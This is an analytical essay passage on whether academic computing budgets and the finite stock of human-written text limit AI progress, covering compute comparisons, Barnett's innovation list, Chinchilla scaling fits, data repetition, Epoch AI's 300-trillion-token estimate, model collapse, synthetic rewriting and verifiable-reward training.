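Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run was for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 7,500 times as much. A Harvard team that kept its 64 GPUs would need about 600 years to match it. The table shows the same comparison for other allocations, using Khandelwal and colleagues' figure of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for an A100.

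| Allocation | FLOP at 40% of full speed | How many would equal Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 A100s for a week (typical academic) | 3 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 million |
| 16 A100s for a week (well supplied) | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 420,000 |
| 64 H100s for 30 days (Kempner award) | 6.6 × 10²² | 7,500 |
| 10,000 H100s for 30 days (all Swiss universities) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 48 |

The assumptions could be off by a factor of a few, but any plausible correction would still leave a single award more than a thousand times smaller than the largest training runs. Harvard does not name the processor for the awards, and with A100s the gap would be about three times wider. The estimate for Grok 4 is also uncertain. Epoch AI labels several such figures "speculative", and its range for Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, runs from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies rarely disclose these numbers, so one of them may have done a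 larger run since.

The last row is based on a national programme that one of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents described and the team checked. If every Swiss university gave its share to one project, that project could repeat Grok 4's training in about four years. A national pool is therefore much closer to the frontier than any of its users, and much of the users' gap comes from dividing the pool. Tan and colleagues describe this problem in Europe, where public computing grants went to separate models for separate languages and no single effort had enough computing power to build a frontier model.

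Concentrated grants have achieved more. A large international collaboration trained BLOOM, an open counterpart to the early GPT models, on a French public supercomputer. The non-profit group LAION trained open versions of CLIP on German and Italian public supercomputers. Tan and colleagues, who include a member of LAION, say that community-built image and audio models of this kind matched or beat similar closed models when they came out. Public machines could keep up with some companies then, when the best models took far less computing power to train.

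### How close to the frontier a new idea has to be

Ellen Zegura, who was acting head of NSF's computing directorate, has accepted that the agency will be "priced out" of the most powerful machines. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, she argues for aiming one level lower, where newer and more disruptive ideas have a better chance. She thinks researchers there must still be within "shooting distance" of the top, because otherwise they have no way to take an idea from its first test to large scale.

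Many important methods started at universities rather than in the labs with the most computing power. Attention, which lets a model give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, came from researchers at universities in Bremen and Montreal in 2014. Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, began at Stanford and Berkeley in 2015, and another Berkeley group made them competitive in 2020. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler way of adjusting a trained model to people's preferences, came from Stanford in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) adds an older example, deep learning for speech and image recognition, which Geoffrey Hinton's group developed at the University of Toronto.

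The Transformer came from Google, but the original work used little computing power. Its inventors trained their models on one machine with eight GPUs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Under the assumptions above, four A100s could do that in less than a day.

Barnett's full list is better evidence than famous examples, which are easy to choose selectively. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied whether limits on computing power would slow the invention of better algorithms. He identified 36 pre-training innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used for the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more operations than it took to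 train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or on no more than eight H100s.

By his figures, 28 of the 36 took no more than about 7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one Kempner award. At least four of those 28 would still have been out of reach, because they were ways of coordinating very large numbers of GPUs and their inventors needed more than 64 at once. That leaves up to two-thirds of the list within reach of one well-supplied academic group.

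The newer entries are much less encouraging, since six of the eight from 2024 took more computing power than a full award provides. Barnett estimates that the computing power behind an innovation has grown about 2.5 times a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If this continues, the median will be about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, or 15 awards. His figures also understate the computing power researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale.

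These numbers show how much computing power researchers used, which may be more than they needed. People with plenty of GPUs have little reason to economise, and Barnett expects that those with fewer would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. But his list contains only methods that a large developer adopted, so it could not include an idea that looked poor on a small machine and that nobody tried on a large one.

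Only seven of the 36 innovations came from universities. The others came from companies, and outsiders know about them because the companies published them. Stanford HAI's directors report that Google DeepMind now holds some papers back for six months and no longer publishes technical details of its leading models. If more companies did the same, the public would learn less about the methods they develop.

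The history also suggests that the inventor of an idea need not have the computing power to test it at scale. A university group could publish the idea, and a company could pay for the large-scale test. This is still possible, but the small experiments must be good enough to persuade the company.

### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether small experiments are good enough. It measures an improvement by how much computing power it saves. If a new method reaches the old one's result with a tenth of the operations, its gain is 10. An earlier study had estimated the total gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer, singly and together, and measured how much worse it became. These experiments explained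 a gain of less than 10, or less than 100 after adding estimates from other research.

They argue that the difference arises because some gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. As computing power C increases, the part of a model's error that training can remove falls roughly as C⁻ᵃ for the LSTM and C⁻ᵇ for the Transformer. The team found that b is larger than a, so the Transformer's gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a and b were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

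In the experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At 2023 computing budgets, the extrapolated gain from switching to the Transformer was about 350-fold. The total gain from all the changes considered was about 3,400-fold, and two changes that depend on scale accounted for 88% of it, measured logarithmically. For a very small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

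The second of those changes shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed that the rule gave too little weight to data. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small models used to derive the rule. By Barnett's estimate, DeepMind's correction took about 10²³ FLOP, more than one and a half Kempner awards.

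This supports Zegura's argument, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power can prevent researchers from discovering improvements as well as from benefiting from them. But their own work is also evidence against this. They are mostly at MIT, and they could see the Transformer's lead growing in models of at most 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. A group with a new design could also test it at several small sizes and measure whether its lead grows.

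That would be harder with an unknown method. Gundlach and colleagues knew which design had won, and they had years of other people's work on how to tune it. Their figures for 2023 also extend the measured trend about a millionfold, so a small error in the exponents would change the result greatly. The hardest case would be a method that does worse than its rivals at every size a university can afford and overtakes them only at larger sizes. No one knows how many such methods there are, since anyone who tried one on a small machine would have had good reason to drop it.

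So Zegura's claim is too strong for most past improvements, which people could recognise on modest machines. It is more plausible for the rare design changes that Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the progress. How much this matters for methods that save data depends partly on whether small experiments can test them, and often they can.

### What open-weight models can replace

Outside researchers do not always have to train a model to study one, because several companies release the weights of theirs. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A researcher with a few GPUs can examine such a model, find its weaknesses and adapt it to new tasks. Academics already work this way. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most, and that about 85% of the papers they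 reviewed were about using or adapting trained models.

Open weights are a good substitute for a large computing budget when a method starts from a finished model, as direct preference optimisation does. Developers can even make some changes to a model's design after it has been trained. Grouped-query attention, which is on Barnett's list, makes a model cheaper to run, and its inventors at Google showed that developers could convert an existing model to it with some extra training.

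Researchers testing a new pre-training method have to train a model from scratch instead of starting with an open-weight one. This especially matters for research on data efficiency. An open-weight model has already been trained on trillions of tokens, so an experiment that starts with it cannot show that a new method would have learned the same things from far fewer.

The supply of open weights also depends on the companies. Tan and colleagues note that Meta and others can stop releasing models or tighten their licences at any time. If they did, a research community that had given up its own pre-training would have only the models it had already downloaded.

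### Growing in total, shrinking as a share

The evidence is against premise 1 if it means that public computing power is falling in absolute terms. The United States and Britain were both adding money in 2026, and Britain plans a large expansion. NAIRR has no permanent status and the ACCESS award is about to end, so the worst near-term danger is a lapse in funding, which could quickly cut off many researchers. That has not happened, and in September NSF was spending money to sustain NAIRR.

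If a collapse of public computing power means a shrinking share, the premise is almost certainly true. According to Epoch AI, the computing power behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow about 3,000-fold in the five years Britain has allowed for its twentyfold expansion of public computing power. Companies may not be able to sustain that pace. OpenAI's total computing capacity has grown more slowly, roughly tripling each year from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Even tripling for five years would mean growth of more than 240-fold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly judged that public programmes in general will give many more people access to computing power but are unlikely to do much to close the gap.

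Public researchers' shrinking share of computing power is enough to keep them from building frontier models or checking how companies build theirs. It is weaker evidence that they can no longer invent anything important, because most of the innovations on Barnett's list were within an academic group's means. That may soon change if the cost of new pre-training methods keeps rising as it did up to 2024.

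## Why current models need so much data, and how much there is

The main support for premise 2, that models built by present methods stop improving when new data stops, is a formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022). The DeepMind team trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. (Parameters are another name for a model's weights.) They then looked for a pattern in each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. The pattern was

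L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The team estimated the other five values from the results.

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

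Models need so much data because b is small. With the published value of 0.28, halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. Enlarging only the model also wastes computing power. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and Hoffmann's team found that a larger budget is best spent increasing N and D by the same factor, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer with ten times the computing power should therefore use about 3.2 times as much text. Under OpenAI's earlier rule, the increase would have been only 1.8 times.

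### The floor under a fixed supply of text

The size term and the data term are added together, so a larger model cannot make up for missing text. Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, makes a convenient example. With the published values (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7, b = 0.28), the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.084 ≈ 1.857.

A model ten times as large, trained on the same text, would reach a loss of 1.812, and one a hundred times as large would reach 1.791. No model trained on that text would get below 1.774, which is E plus the data term. With 300 trillion tokens, the data term would be 0.036 and the lowest possible loss would drop to 1.726. Llama 3's real loss would differ, because Meta used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

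Estimates of how much the missing text harms performance vary widely. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's results from the colours of the points in a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that rounding had distorted the printed values. They also found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this.

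| Fit | E | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | Data term at 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.084 | 0.036 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

The new fit has a higher loss floor, E, and in it more text could remove much less of the loss than in the original fit. For Llama 3, the original fit attributes equal amounts of loss to the model's limited size and its limited data. The new fit attributes 0.081 to size and 0.032 to data, so developers would have more to gain from larger models before the text supply held them back.

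Neither fit gives a precise value for the floor. The standard error of E in the new fit is 0.03, about as large as the fit's data term at 15 trillion tokens. Both fits are also based on training runs of at most 500 billion tokens, so applying them to 300 trillion extrapolates 600-fold. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on such formulas, found that small choices in the fitting can change the conclusions. The advice about balance is more reliable, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it after varying the original analysis in several ways.

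The new fit also explains why Villalobos and colleagues expected progress without new text to plateau after gains equal to those from a hundredfold increase in computing power for balanced training. A balanced model for 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and a loss 0.023 above E. Enlarging the model without limit on the same text would reduce that gap to 0.011. Using a hundred times the computing power, with enough new text to keep the model balanced, would reduce it by about the same amount. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a developer with no new text would need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power to get most of this benefit, and could keep making progress, at a slowing rate, for three to six years.

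### Loss and capability

Loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Hoffmann's team tested the link by training Chinchilla with the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU (a multiple-choice test in many academic and professional subjects), an improvement of more than 7% on Gopher's score.

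The formula gives a difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla of only 0.057 with the original values, or 0.026 with the new ones. Small differences in loss can evidently matter. With either set of values, going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would reduce loss by about four-fifths as much as going from Gopher to Chinchilla did. If loss affected test scores in the same way today, training on the remaining public text would improve models noticeably but would hardly transform them.

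Villalobos and colleagues assume that performance generally rises as loss falls, which holds well enough for comparing similar models. But loss is an average over all tokens, so a model could become much better at the few difficult steps in a proof with little change in its loss. Developers can also improve a model after pre-training, for example with reinforcement learning. The formula is therefore good evidence that pre-training gains would shrink without new text, but much weaker evidence that capabilities would stop rising.

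### What repeated text is worth

Developers who lack new text can train on the same text again. Researchers call each pass through the data an epoch, and most early large language models were trained for only one. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure how much further epochs help. Their 8.7-billion-parameter model, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

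They describe the decline in value with

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. They estimated R\* at about 15. This is close to a geometric series, as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains, in which each epoch is worth about a sixteenth less than the one before. Four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and sixteen are worth about 10.5. Even unlimited repetition is worth no more than 16.

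In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this was too optimistic, because in some of their runs, including ones with 44 epochs, loss began to rise partway through training. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) directly compared training on repeated text with training on fresh text. A second epoch was worth almost as much as new data. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. In about a quarter of the runs Chai and Xiong could check, the model ended up worse than if it had trained on the text only once.

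By their measure, five epochs at the usual balance are worth about three epochs of fresh text, compared with 4.5 under the older formula. They also found that larger models tolerate less repetition of the same text. The best number of epochs on one billion tokens fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. These models are tiny by current standards, and all had the same training recipe. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that measures against overfitting could prevent the harm from repetition. Researchers have started to revise the formulas for scarce data accordingly, as in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026).

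### How Epoch AI arrived at 300 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the number of pages in Google's index by searching for 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew and using the number of results. They got about 250 billion pages, with a plausible range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so these central values give about 440 trillion tokens. Their own estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each value, is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

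Much of this text is of little use. There is no accepted measure of quality, so the team looked at how much web text other researchers could throw away before their models got worse. They concluded that 10 to 40% of the deduplicated text was good enough to train on.

Villalobos and colleagues then increased the total to allow for repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues' results suggested that repetition could multiply a dataset's value by between 3 and 15, but Villalobos and colleagues cut the upper figure to 5 because reaching 15 would take a very wasteful number of epochs. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

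The 300 trillion tokens therefore include repetition, and only about 60 to 100 trillion tokens of the text are unique. Chai and Xiong's results suggest that the lower multiplier of 3 is safer for a balanced model. They also cast doubt on the forecast of three to six more years of progress from larger models, which assumes that a much larger model could still get full value from the repeated text.

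### When the text would run out

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. One projection continued the historical growth of training datasets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other started from forecasts of computing power and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. Combining them gave 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A simpler calculation gives a similar date. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and with 2.4-fold growth a year, training datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years.

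The date comes sooner if developers "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than the balanced rule recommends. They do this because smaller models cost less to run. If a company wants five times the usual number of tokens per parameter on the same training budget, it makes the model about 2.2 times (√5) smaller and trains it on 2.2 times as much text. At 2.4-fold growth a year, that brings the date forward by about eleven months, and the team's own forecast moves to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 needs ten times as much text and moves the forecast to 2025. Llama 3 was overtrained about elevenfold, but Villalobos and colleagues expected less overtraining in the very largest models, where the extra training costs most.

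The team's first version of the study, in 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that about half of any good training set must come from books, scientific papers and similar sources, which left only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality data. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform such collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The evidence on repetition raised it by another two to five times. Demand takes almost four years to grow from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens, so the predicted date moved from 2024 to 2028. Another discovery about what counts as usable text could make the date earlier or later.

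In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10%, according to Villalobos and colleagues.

### What is known in 2026

Developers of open-weight models often say how much data they used. Epoch AI's list, which runs to August 2025, gives these figures for some of the largest.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
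| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University | August 2025 | 23 trillion |

Not all of this data is public text written by people. Llama 4, for example, was also trained on images. The list also gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that is more than six times the figure for the smaller model released with it, and was probably inferred from computing power.

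Training datasets grew 2.4-fold in about a year between Llama 3 and Qwen3, the same rate that Villalobos and colleagues had assumed. If the largest datasets kept growing at that rate from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in the autumn of 2027. Epoch AI's long-run growth rate for language datasets is faster, at 3.7-fold a year, which would bring this forward to about the end of 2026. However, the later datasets for Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 are smaller than Qwen3's, so a steady rise is far from certain.

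Much less is known about closed frontier models. OpenAI and Google did not disclose the datasets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens from the computing power used. Epoch AI lists 4.9 trillion for GPT-4, which shows how imprecise such inferences are. The same method gives about 41 trillion for Grok 4, if all of its estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went into pre-training that balanced model size against the amount of data. Elon Musk, whose company xAI made Grok, has claimed without giving figures that AI training has already used up "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge", according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. The claim could be roughly true of the best text, but the disclosed datasets fall well short of the estimated stock of text.

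The 2024 estimate of that stock still seems to be the standard one. Chai and Xiong relied on it in September 2026.

### Running out and being shut out

Copying text does not use it up, so a company that has run out of new public text can still train its next model on all its old data, but it has no more public text to add. In this respect text differs from gold, although Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on both the stock estimate and the new fit of the formula, compared the use of public text to a "literal gold rush" in an interview carried by Fortune (2024).

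A developer can also be shut out when owners withdraw text it has not yet used. This shrinks the accessible stock, so the developer runs out sooner. But because demand grows 2.4-fold a year, even large losses make little difference to the date. If a fraction s of the stock remains, the developer runs out log(1/s) ÷ log(2.4) years earlier.

| Share of the stock withdrawn | The forecast date moves forward by |
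|---|---|
| 7% | 1 month |
| 33% | 5 to 6 months |
| 50% | 9 to 10 months |
| 90% | 2.6 years |

The first two rows match the highest figures in Longpre and colleagues' audit of website restrictions, 7% for all tokens and 33% for those from the largest sites. If demand grew more slowly, each loss would bring the shortage forward by more. At the lower end of Villalobos and colleagues' range for growth, losing half the stock would bring it forward by about 13 months. The same arithmetic applies to new sources. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding closed platforms and private messages, which might bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens, would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

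Losing half the text would not raise the floor much either. Cutting 300 trillion tokens to 150 trillion raises the data term from 0.036 to 0.044 in the original fit and from 0.011 to 0.014 in the new one. But the formula treats all tokens as equal. Losing half the web's shop pages would do little harm, while losing most news, science and programming forums could do far more harm than the formula predicts.

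Running out of text is also a problem only for developers with enormous budgets. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest Kempner award at Harvard, about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, can train a model on roughly 470 billion tokens, less than a quarter of the openly licensed Common Corpus. Academic groups will run out of computing power long before they run out of text. Premise 2 depends on whether frontier companies can find a replacement for the text they have already used.

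## Substitutes for new human text

Frontier companies already train models on a lot besides public writing. Models write some of the training text, programs grade models' attempts at mathematics and code, and customers and hired experts supply material that never appears on the open web. If any of these can keep capabilities rising without new public text, premise 2 is false.

### Model collapse in a small example

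Synthetic data is training data that a model has produced. The best-known objection to it is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes this as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. The models first lose rare cases, and later their output varies much less and barely resembles the original data.

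The normal distribution, or bell curve, gives a simple example. Suppose a researcher knows the curve's mean, μ, but not its variance, which measures its spread. She draws n numbers from the real curve and estimates the variance as their average squared distance from μ. She then draws n new numbers from a curve with the estimated variance, makes a new estimate from those alone, and continues in this way:

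new variance = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − μ)², where the numbers xᵢ come from the previous fitted curve.

Each estimate of the variance is right on average, but with 100 numbers it is typically off by about 14% (√(2/n) for n numbers). Because every round starts from the last estimate, the errors multiply. An estimate 14% too high followed by one 14% too low leaves 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 of the variance, so the errors do not cancel. After T rounds, the typical variance is roughly e^(−T/n) of its original value. With 100 numbers a round, about 37% is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

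Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, prove that if the sample size never grows, the limited sample in each round almost certainly drives the variance to near zero eventually. The average variance over many runs stays at the original value only because a few runs drift to enormous variances. In a similar example that estimates the mean, they show that doubling the sample size every round keeps the expected squared error at no more than twice that of the first estimate.

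Rare cases disappear first because a small sample can easily miss them. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues imagine a population in which 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of including no red hats, and a model trained on that sample would have no basis for producing one.

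Shumailov's team also tested Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on a small collection of Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of every passage, and trained the next model on those. When they kept none of the original text, the models still learned part of the task but became worse at predicting real articles. By the fifth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

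This experiment probably exaggerates the danger. The models generated text with beam search, which favours the most probable continuations and so removes variety from the start. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that even without the original text, the models' error rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50% above the first model's.

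### Keeping the original data

Developers don't need to throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if they keep it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size to train its successor. The models got worse with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but later models did as well as the first or better when the team added the new stories to the old.

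Later models also had more data because the collections grew, which could have explained the result. To test this, the team replaced the old stories with equally large collections of entirely new ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the originals mattered.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship. If new data replaces old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, round i adds error in proportion to 1/i², because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error is bounded however many rounds there are.

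These language models were tiny, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, which were much more uniform than text on the web. Keeping the old data worked less well for images. In a test with photographs of faces, error rose slowly even when the old data was kept, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Other researchers are less reassured. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites Dohmatob and colleagues' finding that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. Much of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some count any loss of quality compared with real data, while others require the error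 to grow without limit. They conclude that the most alarming forecasts assume developers delete their old data, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. Schaeffer is also a lead author of the experiments on accumulation, so the review is not an independent assessment of those experiments.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a theoretical study of networks of models that learn from one another, supports the view that synthetic data is not harmful in itself. A model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if that data comes from a model with stable sources of its own. Collapse spreads from models that have no such sources.

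In the stall scenario, old web collections such as C4 would be very valuable, because they can keep human writing in later training data. But preventing model collapse only stops models from getting worse. It doesn't show that they can improve, which is the question in premise 2.

### What rewritten text adds

The most successful kind of synthetic text for pre-training is existing text that a model has rewritten. For example, a model can turn a web page into clearer prose or into questions and answers. Most of the information comes from the page, so the result depends less on what the model knows than a textbook written from scratch does.

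*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test. The team, largely at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. With large data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text brought no such gain, and training only on model-written textbooks was notably worse. The best share of rewritten text was around 30%.

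Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages for comparison, so a developer might get part of the gain just by cleaning the data. The same caution applies to *BeyondWeb* (2025), by DatologyAI, which sells data preparation. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a mixture that included DatologyAI's synthetic text, needed 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens from a lightly filtered open web collection. This 7.7-fold advantage shrank to 2.7-fold when the comparison was with Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic dataset. DatologyAI also found that training on model-written continuations of web pages was little better than repeating the pages themselves.

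Faster training is useful, but premise 2 concerns developers who have no more human text. Two experiments from 2026 recreate that shortage on a small scale. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) gave a 300-million-parameter model only 200 million tokens of web text, but as much computing power as it could use. Adding up to 32 rewrites of each page lowered the model's loss on real web text as much as having 1.48 times the original data would have. The benefit seemed to level off at that point. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the equivalent to 1.64 times the original data, and inserting model-written explanations of how each part of a page leads to the next raised it to 1.80 times.

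Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report much larger gains. They gave models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text they would get under the balanced rule. Whenever a model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriting system to produce text that that model had not yet absorbed, rewarding quality and faithfulness to the source. The method gave the equivalent of 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as plain repetition did.

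If such gains held for frontier models, they would delay the shortage by the amounts below. These delays are based on Villalobos and colleagues' assumption that demand for text keeps growing 2.4-fold a year.

| Method | Gain over well-used or repeated human text | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 32 rewrites per page (Kim and colleagues) | 1.48 | 5 months |
| Rewrites joined into one document (Kim and colleagues) | 1.64 | 7 months |
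| Inserted explanations (Kim and colleagues) | 1.80 | 8 months |
| Rewriting adapted to the model (Yu and Xiong) | 3.4 to 5.2 | 17 to 23 months |

The figures differ partly because Kim and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, while Yu and Xiong measured scores on nine tests of knowledge, language and common sense. Turning pages into questions and answers may improve a small model's scores on such tests more than its ability to predict web pages. This could also be why Yu and Xiong's two larger models did better than models trained on the same amount of fresh human text.

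Both teams also used rewriting models trained on far more text than the student model was. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge that leaked from the rewriter to the student, and a frontier developer has no better-informed model to use as a rewriter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue from further tests that leakage does not explain all of the gain. Other results support them. Kang and colleagues found that a rewriting model with 70 billion parameters was no better than one with 8 billion, and DatologyAI saw little improvement above 3 billion. Larger rewriters should have helped more if their own knowledge were the main benefit.

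DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using the technique substantially or seeing real gains from it. Public groups can use it too. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared different instructions, rewriting models and source texts, and used the best combination to build a dataset of 486 billion tokens. The largest Kempner award at Harvard would be enough to train a balanced model on slightly fewer tokens than that.

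Rewriting a fixed stock of text makes it more useful, though so far the gain looks modest. Rewriting cannot add facts or ideas that are missing from both the text and the model that rewrites it.

### Tasks that a program can mark

A program that checks a model's answers can add information that no existing text contains, namely which of those answers are correct. Researchers call training on these results reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

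1. A developer chooses a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes several different solutions.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against the tests. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0.
4. Training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
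5. The updated model tries more problems.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, gives the example of a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers. The function must return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. These three tests can check any number of attempts without anyone having to write a correct solution. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on answers that can be checked this way became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

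Reinforcement learning requires a model that already succeeds sometimes. If every attempt fails, none earns a reward and there is nothing to reinforce, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, that falls to 1.6%. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) expresses doubt that the method could produce advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2. The model therefore first needs enough pre-training on human text to succeed at least occasionally.

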